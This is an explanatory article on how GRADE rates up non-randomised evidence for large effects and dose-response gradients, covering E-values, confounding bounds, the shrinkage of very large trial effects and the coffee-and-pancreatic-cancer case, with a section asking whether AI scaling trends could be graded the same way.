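# Rating up evidence for large effects and dose-response gradients, and whether AI scaling trends qualify

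## How GRADE rates evidence and when it rates up

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for rating how sure one can be of the findings of a body of medical research. An international working group of methodologists, clinicians and guideline writers has been developing it since 2000. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 100 organisations have adopted it, including the World Health Organization. The text is a chapter in the author manual of Cochrane, a publisher of systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the studies on one question.

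People who use GRADE initially rate evidence from nonrandomized studies as low certainty. They may raise the rating if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the remaining biases all work against the finding. Arguments about AI often follow a similar pattern. People treat a smooth rise in capability as developers use more computing power, or a single astonishing feat, as strong evidence even though nobody ran a trial. Whether this is justified depends on the purpose of GRADE's criteria for rating up.

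### Relative risk and confounding

Suppose researchers follow 2,000 people, half of whom work with some chemical, and count the cases of a disease.

| Group | People | Cases | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Unexposed | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

The relative risk (RR) is the risk among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed, here 3% ÷ 1% = 3. An RR of 1 means no difference, and an RR below 1 means that the exposed had the lower risk. The ratio doesn't show how common the disease is. A treatment with an RR of 0.75 lowers a risk of 80% to 60%, but a risk of 20% only to 15%. Schünemann and colleagues give that example in the Cochrane chapter, but still recommend relative measures for pooling studies because they tend to vary less across populations than absolute differences do.

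An RR of 3 does not show that the chemical tripled anyone's risk. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes several studies that found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee. The cause was smoking. Smokers drank more coffee than other people, and the more they smoked, the more coffee they drank. Smoking was a confounder, a third factor that influences the outcome and is associated with the exposure, so it can create the appearance of an effect or hide a real one.

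For example, suppose coffee has no effect on a disease that occurs in 4% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers. Suppose also that 800 of 1,000 coffee drinkers smoke, compared with 200 of 1,000 people who don't drink coffee. The coffee drinkers then have 34 cases (32 + 2) and the others have 16 (8 + 8), so the RR is about 2.1 even though coffee has no effect. A researcher who had recorded smoking could compare coffee drinkers with the others separately among smokers and non-smokers, and would find an RR of 1 in each group.

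That correction works only for factors the researcher measured well. Residual confounding is the confounding that remains after adjustment, for example because the questionnaire recorded smoking crudely or because nobody thought of some other factor. In a large enough trial, randomisation balances smoking and every other factor, known or unknown, about evenly between the groups. GRADE treats non-randomised studies, also called observational studies, with more caution because of this difference.

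### What the four levels measure

GRADE rates the evidence for each outcome separately, using four levels of certainty. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) defines high certainty as strong confidence that the true effect lies close to the estimate. At moderate certainty, the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. At low certainty, it may well be substantially different, and at very low certainty, it probably is. Outcomes are rated separately, so one trial can provide different levels of certainty for different outcomes. For example, a trial without blinding, in which doctors know who had which treatment, can give high certainty about deaths but less about strokes, because knowing the treatment can bias a diagnosis of stroke more easily than a count of deaths.

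"Close to the estimate" is vague, and the GRADE Working Group has since made the definition more precise. Its guidance, revised in 2023, defines certainty of evidence as how certain raters are that the true effect "lies on one side of a particular threshold, or in a particular range". An official 2017 paper, *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence*, had already addressed what raters are supposed to be certain of.

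The choice of threshold can change the rating of the same data. In the handbook, Schünemann and colleagues describe seven randomised trials comparing angioplasty with surgery for narrowed arteries. Sixteen of 1,482 patients died after angioplasty, and 19 of 1,465 died after surgery. The RR is 0.85, but its 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) runs from 0.43 to 1.66, so judging by the ratio alone, either treatment could be much safer. The absolute difference, however, is 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 1.0. Someone who thinks a difference of less than one point doesn't matter to patients can therefore be confident that neither treatment has an important advantage, but someone who thinks half a point matters can't be.

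### From starting point to final rating

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from non-randomised studies at low. A case series, which follows treated patients without a comparison group, also starts at low and almost always drops to very low. Raters then consider five reasons for rating down, most of which can lower the rating by one or two levels.

- **Risk of bias** covers flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies. Eight observational studies of early treatment for influenza made no adjustment for age, lung disease or vaccination, and the evidence fell from low to very low.
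- **Inconsistency** means that the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness** is a gap between what researchers studied and what the question asks. A panel that wanted to know about bird flu had good trials of antiviral drugs against seasonal flu, and rated them down two levels. Measuring bone density when the question is about fractures is the same kind of fault.
- **Imprecision** usually comes from small numbers. One trial of probiotics for Crohn's disease had 11 patients.
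- **Publication bias** arises when disappointing studies stay in the drawer. Of 74 antidepressant trials submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration, the agency viewed 38 as positive, and 37 of those reached print. Of the 36 that it viewed as negative, 14 did.

Raters consider the three reasons for rating up only after this. A large effect, usually an RR above 2 or below 0.5, can add one level, and a very large effect, usually an RR above 5 or below 0.2, can add two. A dose-response gradient, in which the outcome changes step by step with the amount of exposure, can add one level, provided that a confounder did not produce the gradient, as one did with coffee. The third reason, also worth one level, applies when all plausible residual confounding would have shrunk the observed effect, or would have produced an effect where the studies found none. For example, if only the sicker patients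 receive a drug and they still do better than the rest, the drug's true effect is probably larger than the observed one.

Observational studies found that the odds of a head injury were 0.31 times as high for cyclists who wore helmets as for those who didn't, with an interval from 0.26 to 0.37. Schünemann and colleagues saw no obvious bias that could explain so large a difference, and rated the evidence up from low to moderate.

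The order matters because the reasons for rating up mostly address confounding. A hidden factor is less likely to produce a huge effect or a regular gradient than a small, irregular difference. These reasons do much less to address other faults. A large effect on bone density is still not an effect on fractures, and a large effect in the only published study does not show what the unpublished studies found. In the handbook, Schünemann and colleagues therefore tell raters that they should only rarely rate up evidence with serious limitations under any of the five headings. Guyatt and colleagues have raters look for a large effect once non-randomised evidence has come through the first stage without dropping from low to very low.

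Rating up hardly ever applies to randomised trials. The handbook says that a trial could be rated up in theory, but that its editors have yet to find a compelling example. The Cochrane chapter is slightly more permissive about trials that have already been rated down, but only in unusual circumstances. This makes sense if the main purpose of rating up is to address concerns about confounding, which a sound trial does not raise.

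Reviewers add and subtract levels under GRADE, but they rely on judgment to decide when to do so. If the evidence raises three borderline concerns, none serious enough to lower the rating by itself, one reviewer might leave it at high and another might rate it moderate. The handbook's editors accept either rating as long as the reviewers explain it. They claim that the system is transparent, but not that two teams will always agree.

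### Starting at high with ROBINS-I

Raters who use ROBINS-I (Risk Of Bias In Non-randomised Studies of Interventions) may instead start every kind of study at high. Reviewers using this tool list the confounders that matter to their question and then answer a series of questions in seven areas of possible bias. Because the tool already accounts for the lack of randomisation, starting non-randomised studies lower would count the same fault twice. The working group set out this procedure in the eighteenth of its *GRADE Guidelines*. In *Effectiveness of outpatient financing reform from health savings accounts to pooling scheme*, a review of health insurance reform in China, the reviewers started their non-randomised studies at high and then looked for reasons to rate them down.

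Non-randomised evidence assessed with ROBINS-I starts at high but is usually rated down. According to Schünemann and colleagues in the Cochrane chapter, it should generally lose two levels for confounding and for how people came to be in each group, which brings it back to low. Very few examples exist where a smaller deduction was appropriate. Evidence at critical risk of bias loses three levels. The two routes should therefore end at the same rating. The main difference is that raters must justify going up from low on the older route, and not coming down from high with ROBINS-I.

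Guyatt and colleagues also cite studies in which review teams often used the tool's first version incorrectly, misunderstood its questions and found it slow to use. They prefer the low start in Core GRADE, a seven-part series in the medical journal *BMJ* that reduces the system to its essentials. The fourth part, from May 2025, lists only two reasons for rating up, a large effect and a dose-response gradient. It moves the direction of bias to the earlier stage, where it can be a reason for not rating down. An appendix offers a version without rating up, in which non-randomised studies with large effects or a credible gradient begin at moderate or high.

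The current list of reasons for rating up depends on the document. The Cochrane chapter and the 2013 handbook both give three reasons. Cochrane expects the newer *GRADE Book* to fully replace the handbook by the end of 2026.

### What AI assessments have to weigh

The vision statement in the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* covers decisions "across all sectors", so it is reasonable to try the rules outside medicine. In AI, the closest equivalent of a dose is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, estimate that the largest training runs have passed 10²⁶ operations and that compute for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its compute, size or amount of training data. Ten times the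 compute tends to bring a predictable improvement. This has held over six orders of magnitude in model size, but the formulas summarize past observations and could fail beyond them. Developers usually report capabilities as scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks.

Bengio and colleagues wrote for governments, with guidance from over 100 experts, and much of the evidence they had to weigh consisted of trends or single results. One trend was in the length of the software tasks that AI agents could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human professional. That length had been doubling about every seven months and stood at roughly half an hour in 2025. Among the single results, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and in July 2025 two companies' models each solved five of the six problems at the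 International Mathematical Olympiad. None of these cases involved random assignment, so under GRADE's usual rules such evidence would start at low certainty.

The report has no such starting point. Its front matter defines no confidence scale, and its first chapter does not formally grade its findings on capabilities and trends. Bengio and colleagues express confidence in ordinary words. They write that some risks have "robust empirical evidence", while the case for others relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They call one development "likely" and another "plausible", and write that "most experts agree" on a list of things that AI can and cannot do. Passages headed "Evidence gaps" describe what is still unknown.

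The report's numbers come from forecasters. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20% that six years of AI progress might soon happen in two, and generalists with a strong forecasting record gave 8%. The report also includes four OECD scenarios for 2030, all considered plausible, which range from stagnation to dramatic acceleration. GRADE would not give the forecasts an evidence level, because the handbook's editors treat expert opinion as an interpretation of evidence and want to know what evidence it is based on.

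An assessment this broad could use a scale like the one that authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change have had since 2010. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) describes its five levels of confidence, from very low to very high, which depend on how much evidence there is, how good it is and how far experts agree. The AI report contains many of the materials for a rating. For example, Bengio and colleagues point out that the software tasks behind the seven-month doubling leave out the incomplete information and coordination of real projects, a gap that a GRADE rater would record as indirectness. But they never say how much the gap should lower certainty, or whether the regularity of the trend should raise it again. A rater would also have to decide which claim to rate, because "the next model will score higher on this test" and "the next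 model will do more harm" are different outcomes and need separate ratings.

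## Large effects and how strong a hidden cause would have to be

GRADE's cut-offs for rating up for a large effect are an RR of 2 or 0.5 for one level and 5 or 0.2 for two. They date back to at least 2011, when the ninth of the *GRADE Guidelines* described a large effect as the most common reason for rating up. The cut-offs below 1 are the reciprocals of those above 1, so halving a risk counts as much as doubling it.

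Guyatt and colleagues consider rating up for a large effect only if the evidence has not already been rated down to very low and the estimate is precise enough to exclude values that fall short of the cut-off. An RR of 3 with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.5 would fail the second condition, because the true value could easily be 1.5. Even when both conditions hold, raters must consider rating up but don't have to do it.

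### Infant sleeping position

Guyatt and colleagues illustrate the rule with sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby. A systematic review of observational studies found that the odds of SIDS were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for babies who slept on their backs, with an interval from 2.98 to 6.68. The whole interval is above 2 and the estimate is below 5, so the evidence goes up one level, from low to moderate.

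That figure is an odds ratio, but the cut-offs are meant for relative risks. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When an outcome is as rare as SIDS, the chance that it doesn't happen is almost 1, so the odds and the risk are nearly equal. When an outcome is common, they differ. If 80% of one group and 40% of another fall ill, the RR is 2, but the odds are 4 and 0.67, which makes the odds ratio 6. A rater who mistook that 6 for an RR would rate the evidence up two levels when it is borderline for one.

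VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, treat an odds ratio as an RR if fewer than about 15% of people have the outcome, and otherwise take its square root. An odds ratio of 6 then becomes about 2.4, much closer to the true RR of 2. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, warns that converting can be problematic and directly works out limits on confounding for odds ratios. The conversion can decide a rating. The cycle helmet studies gave an odds ratio of 0.31, well below 0.5. If head injuries were common among the cyclists in those studies, the converted value would be the square root, 0.56, and the evidence would lose its extra level.

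Schünemann and colleagues also use the sleeping example in the handbook, with an odds ratio of 4.1. They add that SIDS fell by 50% to 70% in many countries after campaigns that began in the 1980s urged parents to put babies to sleep on their backs. With an RR of 4.1, we would expect a fall of that size if between a third and three quarters of babies had slept on their fronts and all of them then stopped. Before-and-after comparisons have their own weaknesses, but if some trait of the parents had been the real cause, changing the babies' position should not have made much difference.

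### How strong a confounder has to be

Suppose an exposure has no effect, and one hidden factor accounts for the whole association. Let *a* be the factor's relative risk with the exposure, meaning the factor is *a* times as common among the exposed as among the unexposed. Let *b* be its relative risk with the outcome, meaning people with the factor have *b* times the risk of people without it. In the earlier coffee example, smoking was four times as common among coffee drinkers and made the disease four times as likely, so *a* and *b* were both 4.

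Both links must be at least as strong as the RR they produce together. Even if every exposed person had the factor and no unexposed person did, the exposed group would have only *b* times the risk. The RR can't exceed *a* either, because both groups share the same baseline risk and only the extra risk from the factor is *a* times as large among the exposed. To account for an observed RR of 5, a hidden factor must therefore be at least five times as common among the exposed and multiply the risk at least fivefold. Cornfield and colleagues used this argument in 1959 against the statistician Ronald Fisher, who had suggested that a shared genetic cause might explain the association between smoking and lung cancer.

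The coffee example shows that these minimums are too generous to the confounder, since two links of 4 produced an RR of only 2.1. The exact limit follows from a little algebra. If a share *p* of the unexposed have the factor, then a share *a* × *p* of the exposed have it, and

RR = [1 + (*b* − 1) × *a* × *p*] / [1 + (*b* − 1) × *p*]

This ratio rises with *p*, but *a* × *p* can't go above 1, because no more than 100% of the exposed can have the factor. The worst case is therefore *p* = 1/*a*, which gives

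B = (*a* × *b*) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

B is the bounding factor, the largest RR that a confounder with those two links can produce when the exposure has no effect. In the coffee example, B is 16/7, or about 2.3. The RR there was only 2.1 because just 80% of the coffee drinkers smoked.

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved that the same limit holds in far more general cases. The confounder can have any number of levels, its effect can differ between the exposed and the unexposed, and it can consist of several factors, provided that *a* and *b* describe all of them together. If the exposure does have some effect, the true RR is at least the observed RR divided by B.

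*Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (2023) lists, among the strong assumptions behind some analyses of this kind, that 100% of the exposed have the confounder. The derivation above uses that figure as the worst case, so it doesn't have to be true. A confounder too weak to explain an association in the worst case is too weak in any other. But one that is strong enough in the worst case may create very little bias if few people have it.

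### The E-value

VanderWeele and Ding turned the bounding factor into a single number by supposing that the two links are equally strong. Setting *a* and *b* both to *x* makes B equal to *x*²/(2*x* − 1). Solving for the *x* at which B reaches the observed RR gives the E-value:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The E-value for an RR below 1 is calculated from its reciprocal. An RR of 2 has an E-value of 3.4, an RR of 5 has 9.5, and an RR of 10 has 19.5. So an exposure with no effect could show an RR of 2 if a hidden factor were 3.4 times as common among the exposed and multiplied the risk by 3.4. One link could be weaker, but the other would then have to be much stronger. In Ding and VanderWeele's example, an RR of 2.5 has an E-value of 4.4, but if the link with the exposure is only 3, the link with the outcome has to be 10.

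These figures make GRADE's cut-offs of 2 and 5 look sensible. VanderWeele and Ding observe that twofold and threefold effects occur in biomedical and social research but aren't particularly common, and that a single factor with links of that size to both the exposure and the outcome is rarer still. A confounder with two links of 3 can create an RR of at most 1.8, just below the first cut-off. Links of 8 and 10 can create an RR of at most 4.7, which is still below the second. Guyatt and colleagues justify the cut-offs in the same way, citing modelling studies in which a confounder that could explain an RR above 2 was unlikely and one that could explain an RR above 5 was very unlikely.

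All this concerns whether there is any effect, but the threshold in a GRADE rating need not be "no effect". Ding and VanderWeele give a more general formula for the two equal links that would reduce an observed RR to some other true value T:

[RR + √(RR × (RR − T))] / T

| Observed RR | Links needed if the true RR is 1 | Links needed if the true RR is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | none |
| 3 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
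| 5 | 9.5 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 19.5 | 9.5 |

An RR of 5 is very secure evidence that the exposure has some effect, but much less secure evidence that it more than doubles the risk, because a confounder linked to both the exposure and the outcome by risk ratios of 4.4 could have raised a true RR of 2 to 5. This makes it only slightly more secure than an RR of 2 is as evidence of any effect. Rating up two levels from low gives high certainty, and a reader who sees "high" next to an RR of 5 may well assume that it covers the size of the effect too. It would take an RR of 10 to support a doubling of risk as securely as an RR of 5 supports some effect.

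Sampling error weakens the argument further, so VanderWeele and Ding also calculate an E-value for the confidence limit nearest to 1. In their example study, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies who were exclusively breastfed, with an interval from 1.8 to 8.7. The researchers had adjusted for birth weight, income and education, among other things, but not for whether the mother smoked. If smoking quadrupled the risk of such deaths and was twice as common among mothers who used formula, B would be 1.6, and the RR could fall to about 2.4 but not to 1. The E-value is 7.2 for the estimate but only 3.0 for the lower limit. A GRADE rater would also hesitate, because the interval includes values below 2.

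This calculation is needed even when the p-value is low. VanderWeele and Ding compare two more findings about breastfeeding. For childhood leukaemia, the RR was 0.80, with a p-value below 0.001 and an E-value of 1.8. For the mother's risk of ovarian cancer, the odds ratio was 0.5, with a higher p-value of 0.006 and an E-value of 3.4. The leukaemia association was less likely to be due to chance, but a modest confounder could explain it. A larger study that found the same RR would have a lower p-value but the same E-value for the estimate.

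### A GRADE proposal for smaller effects

Many exposures that matter to public health have RRs well below 2. *Interpretable Discovery of Heterogeneous Causal Dose-Response Curves* (2026) estimates that death rates in counties exposed to 9 micrograms per cubic metre were 1.089 times what they would be at 5. The E-value is 1.40. If the estimate is right, a 9% rise across whole counties means a great many deaths, but the effect is too small to be rated up under GRADE's cut-offs.

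Verbeek, Whaley and colleagues, writing for the GRADE Working Group, proposed a way to address this problem in *An approach to quantifying the potential importance of residual confounding* (2021). Reviewers would first estimate the association at the exposure levels that matter and calculate its E-value. Next they would choose a known, strong confounder with good data as a reference, and use the E-value to assess how much of the association it could account for. Finally they would judge how likely any remaining confounding is to bias the result. The concept paper tries the method on three case studies and discusses its feasibility, but does not change the rule.

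The third step matters most, because an E-value is hard to interpret without comparing it with a real confounder. Suppose the RR is 1.3, which gives an E-value of 1.9, and the reference confounder is smoking. If smoking triples the risk of the disease and is 1.5 times as common among the exposed, B is 1.29, enough to explain nearly the whole association. If the studies have already adjusted well for smoking, reviewers can ask whether any other confounder of comparable strength remains.

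### The dispute over E-values

Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found 516 E-values in 87 papers published by the end of 2018. The median E-value was 1.82 where researchers thought confounding was unlikely to affect their result and 1.88 where they thought it was likely. Researchers who thought their results were safe don't seem to have been persuaded by the size of the E-value.

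Some articles seriously misuse the E-value. *Geotemporospatial and causal inference epidemiological analysis of US survey*, an article on cannabis and birth defects, reports that E-values above 1.25 "are generally considered to indicate causal effects". An RR of about 1.04 gives an E-value of 1.25, so almost any association that a large dataset can detect would pass. VanderWeele and Ding had declined to propose a cut-off for E-values because they thought the 0.05 cut-off for p-values had caused enough harm.

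The more serious objections are to the E-value itself. Ioannidis and colleagues argued that it can be too reassuring, because if dozens of unknown confounders exist, their combined effect could be very strong even if each is modest. For example, if three independent factors each double the risk, and each is present in all the exposed and half the unexposed, one factor alone creates an RR of 1.33, but the three together create an RR of 2.4, which passes GRADE's first cut-off. Greenland, by contrast, argued that a low E-value can cause needless alarm, because adjusting for strong confounders such as age and sex also removes part of the bias from unmeasured factors correlated with them.

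Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, showed that both complaints can be valid for the same data. Using the records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients, they compared later diagnoses of depression, anxiety or stress between those who had taken non-aspirin anti-inflammatory drugs before their cancer diagnosis and those who hadn't. Adjusting for all 14 recorded background factors gave an RR of about 1.15, which they treated as the true effect. Then they pretended not to have measured some or all of the factors.

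The unadjusted RR was 1.24, so confounding had inflated it by only about 7%. The E-value was 1.79, but the true links of the 14 factors taken together were about 10 with drug use and 261 with the diagnoses. They are so large because *a* and *b* compare the most extreme combinations of factors, however few patients have them. Anyone who found 1.79 reassuring would have badly underestimated the links. Applying the bounding factor to the true links would have shown only that the true RR was at least 0.13, which is too low to be useful. Even after adjustment for the five most influential factors, when the real bias was below 1%, the bound was only 0.70.

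VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, had already conceded that with several unmeasured confounders even a large E-value would not provide much evidence of causation. But they add that if three or four important confounders are known and missing, nobody should use those data to answer the question. They see the method as most helpful when there is one known unmeasured confounder, or when a study has adjusted for every known confounder and the worry is about an unknown one. They recommend that researchers report the E-value for the confidence limit, name the confounders they have in mind, and compare the E-value with the strength of measured factors. They also point out that the alternative to an E-value is often no discussion of unmeasured confounding, which was apparently missing from 52 of 69 comparison papers from the same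 journals.

Sjölander and Greenland accept that the E-value is useful when the concern is a single known confounder, but think such cases are very uncommon. The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests, since both want people to reason about actual confounders. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) builds that reasoning into the calculation by estimating the probability that confounding exceeds the E-value. This estimate requires a prior view of how strong confounders in the field tend to be.

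The critics mainly object that the E-value is just the observed RR in another form and contains no information about confounders. The same objection applies to GRADE's cut-offs of 2 and 5, which use the RR directly. The cut-offs are most convincing when studies have adjusted for the main known causes of the outcome and the question is whether one further factor could explain the remaining association. For an outcome with many poorly measured causes, an RR of 2.5 is weaker evidence than GRADE's rule implies.

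### What later trials did to very large effects

The confounding argument also takes the observed RR as given. VanderWeele and Ding say that the E-value does not address measurement error, selection bias or selective reporting. A check on how often very large effects hold up should therefore use replications by other researchers.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions* (2012), Pereira and colleagues examined 3,082 Cochrane reviews containing 85,002 forest plots, charts that show the results of all the trials of one comparison on one outcome. They counted an effect as very large if the odds ratio was at least 5 and the p-value was below 0.05. In 9.7% of the plots, the first published trial had such an effect, and in another 6.1% only a later trial did.

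Pereira and colleagues compared these effects with the results of meta-analyses that included other trials. Of the very large effects found in first trials, 90% became smaller, and the median odds ratio fell from 11.88 to 4.20. Of those found in later trials, 98% became smaller, and the median fell from 10.02 to 2.60. The real shrinkage was probably greater, because the meta-analyses still included the trials that had found the very large effects. Of 500 topics with a very large effect that were examined more closely, 46 still had one at a p-value below 0.001, and none of the 46 concerned deaths. The only treatment in the whole database with a large, well-supported survival benefit was the use of a machine outside the body to oxygenate the blood of newborns with severe respiratory failure (extracorporeal oxygenation).

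Four years later, another team asked whether a very large effect in one randomised trial could mean that no further trials are needed. They started from the same 85,002 plots but used a threshold of RR at least 5 or at most 0.2, and looked for cases with a large later trial, meaning at least 200 events and 200 non-events. Only 44 cases met all their criteria. The large trial found a smaller effect in 43 of them, and in 19 it found no significant effect in the same direction.

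When the original trial's p-value was below 0.001, the large trial confirmed the direction of the effect in 19 of 21 cases, compared with only 6 of the other 23. The 44 cases may also be unrepresentative, because researchers have more reason to run a large trial when they doubt the first result, and would rarely run one for an effect so obvious that everyone believed it.

Confounding is a poor explanation for this record, because the trials were randomised. But the typical trial with a very large effect was tiny. In Pereira and colleagues' sample, the median number of events was 18 in first trials and 15 in later ones. Suppose a treatment truly halves a risk, and a trial with 50 patients in each group records 15 events. The expected split is 10 to 5, but a standard exact test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the split is at least 12 to 3, which is a fourfold difference. A trial of that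 size can't both find the true effect and reach significance, so a collection of significant results from small trials will contain exaggerated effects.

Flaws in the trials contribute too. Only nine of the original trials in the 44 cases were rated at low risk of bias. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* found a similar pattern in more recent trials. Small trials made the treatments look better, with odds ratios that were on average 0.85 times those from large trials, and 0.81 times for small trials published before the first large one. The small trials were also more prone to bias, particularly from missing data and from how researchers measured outcomes.

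This evidence shows why raters need the condition about precision, but it doesn't give a shrinkage rate for observational studies, which are often much larger than these trials. Suppose an observational study has 50 people in each group, with 12 cases among the exposed and 2 among the unexposed. The RR is 6 and its E-value is 11.5, which looks very strong, but the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 25, and the E-value for the lower limit is only 2.2. This lower E-value allows somewhat for chance but not for selective publication. If twenty teams ran such a study and only the most striking result was published, its interval would be the same as if no other team had run one.

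## Dose-response gradients and when they count

To look for a large effect, a rater compares people who had the exposure with people who didn't. Many exposures come in amounts, so researchers can also check whether people who had more of the exposure had more of the outcome. In 1965, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill included this kind of gradient among nine considerations for judging cause and effect. His example was smoking, where the death rate from lung cancer rose in a straight line with the number of cigarettes smoked daily. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, quote Hill's view that the gradient adds "a very great deal" to the simpler finding that smokers have a higher death rate.

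A confounder can explain a dose-response gradient only if it becomes more common, or stronger, as the dose rises. A gene that makes people start smoking but has no influence on how much they smoke could create a difference between smokers and non-smokers, but not a gradient among smokers. Hill thought that researchers should easily detect anything so closely tied to the amount of smoking.

That constraint is real, but how much it excludes depends on how rare such factors are. Shimonovich and colleagues think that confounding can easily produce a gradient, and that gradients are therefore weaker evidence than most people believe. For example, if people who drink more alcohol also tend to live in more crowded homes, tuberculosis rates could rise steadily with drinking even if alcohol had no effect on them.

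### Straight lines, thresholds and curves

Hill had a straight line in mind, but *GRADE guidance 38* (Murad, Verbeek and colleagues, 2023), the working group's detailed guidance on gradients, allows for many shapes. Most of its examples are monotonic, meaning the outcome never changes direction as the dose rises. In a log-linear model, each extra unit of dose multiplies the risk by the same factor. If that factor is 1.1, ten units multiply the risk by 2.6. In a log-log model, each doubling of the dose multiplies the risk by the same factor, so going from 1 unit to 2 has the same proportional effect as going from 50 to 100. Researchers use the log-log model when the response rises quickly at low doses and then more slowly.

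Other curves have a threshold, below which nothing happens, or a plateau. The risk of severe COVID-19 fell with physical activity but flattened at roughly the equivalent of 150 minutes of moderate exercise a week. If everyone in a study is on the flat part of a curve, researchers will find no gradient even though the exposure has an effect, so the absence of a gradient is weak evidence against an effect. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* gives the example of inhaled corticosteroids, which presumably improve lung function in people with asthma, although researchers found no dose-response relationship.

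The shape of a dose-response gradient also depends on how researchers measure the dose. In a study of 11,403 men, blood markers of inhaled smoke rose roughly in line with reported smoking up to 20 cigarettes a day. But in men who smoked more than 40, the markers were 35% lower than expected, because heavy smokers inhale less from each cigarette. The number of cigarettes therefore exaggerates the difference in dose between heavy and moderate smokers.

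Some dose-response curves change direction. In a meta-analysis of 230 cohort studies, death rates followed a J-shape with body mass index, so the lowest rate was not at the lowest weight. Murad and colleagues accept that such a curve can raise certainty, but because the same formula predicts the outcome in different settings, not because harm rises steadily with exposure. The J-shape appeared, with minor variations, in men and women, in white people and African Americans, and in smokers and non-smokers. Even so, one arm of a J may be causal and the other due to confounding. For instance, people who are already ill often lose weight, which would raise the death rate at low weights.

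### Coffee and pancreatic cancer

According to Murad and colleagues, a confounder produces a dose-response gradient for an exposure that has no effect when the outcome has a gradient with the confounder and the confounder is closely associated with the exposure. They expect both conditions to be common because both nearly follow from the definition of a confounder.

Suppose again that coffee has no effect on a disease that occurs in 1% of non-smokers and 4% of smokers, but that people who drink more coffee are more likely to smoke.

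| Cups per day | Share who smoke | Risk of disease | RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.6% | 1.0 |
| 1–2 | 40% | 2.2% | 1.4 |
| 3–4 | 60% | 2.8% | 1.8 |
| 5 or more | 80% | 3.4% | 2.1 |

The risk rises by the same amount at each step. Smoking is a yes-or-no factor here, so a confounder can produce a gradient without having many levels, as long as it becomes more common as coffee drinking increases.

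The real gradient, from a case-control study published in 1981, was steeper. Compared with people who drank no coffee, the RR of pancreatic cancer was 2.1 for one or two cups a day, 2.8 for three or four, and 3.2 for five or more. Murad and colleagues attribute this gradient to smoking. They cite RRs of 1.5, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 for people who smoked 10, 20, 30 and 40 cigarettes a day, and report that coffee drinking rose by 0.10 cups for each extra daily cigarette.

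Later studies that followed people over time found no sign that coffee causes the disease. *Coffee and alcohol consumption and the risk of pancreatic cancer* reports no increased risk among coffee drinkers in two American cohorts with 288 cases. In a cohort of never-smokers described in CancerNetwork's *Coffee and Pancreatic Cancer Risk Among Never-Smokers*, the earlier gradient was absent, with RRs of 1.02, 0.96 and 0.87 for the same three levels of coffee drinking.

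But smoking is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A confounder can't create an RR larger than its own link with the outcome, and the highest RR in the smoking figures is 2.1. Even the RR for one or two cups would require all of those drinkers to smoke 40 cigarettes a day and none of the non-drinkers to smoke. Smoking may have been more dangerous for the people in the 1981 study than those figures suggest, but MacMahon and Yen (1981), in *Coffee and Cancer of the Pancreas*, had already adjusted for it. The RRs were still 1.8 for up to two cups and 2.7 for three or more, and they reported that controlling for cigarettes did not affect the association.

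The comparison group may also have biased the result. The researchers compared their cancer patients with other hospital patients, and critics pointed out that many of these might have had gastrointestinal disorders. If people with stomach trouble had cut down on coffee, the comparison group would have drunk less than the general population, and coffee would have looked more dangerous than it was. In The Epi Monitor's *Coffee and Pancreatic Cancer*, MacMahon said that the relative risks fell when the researchers excluded patients with these disorders, but the association remained. The men in the study also showed no clear gradient. MacMahon thought that could easily be chance, but in a study of 369 cases, chance could also make a gradient look clearer than it is.

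This gradient was statistically significant and remained after adjustment for the obvious confounder, but it still turned out not to be causal. That is more worrying than the usual version of the story, in which a careful researcher could have avoided the mistake by asking about smoking.

### Patients who took more of their placebo

In the Coronary Drug Project, some of the patients who seemed to benefit from a higher dose were taking a placebo. The trial tested clofibrate and other drugs that alter blood fats in people who had survived a heart attack. Curt Furberg's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*, in the James Lind Library, reports that five-year mortality was 18.2% with clofibrate and 19.4% with placebo, a difference that could easily be chance. But about a third of the patients took less than 80% of their pills, according to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation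 of randomised controlled trials*, so it was natural to ask how the others did.

| Group | Died, took at least 80% of pills | Died, took less |
|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% |

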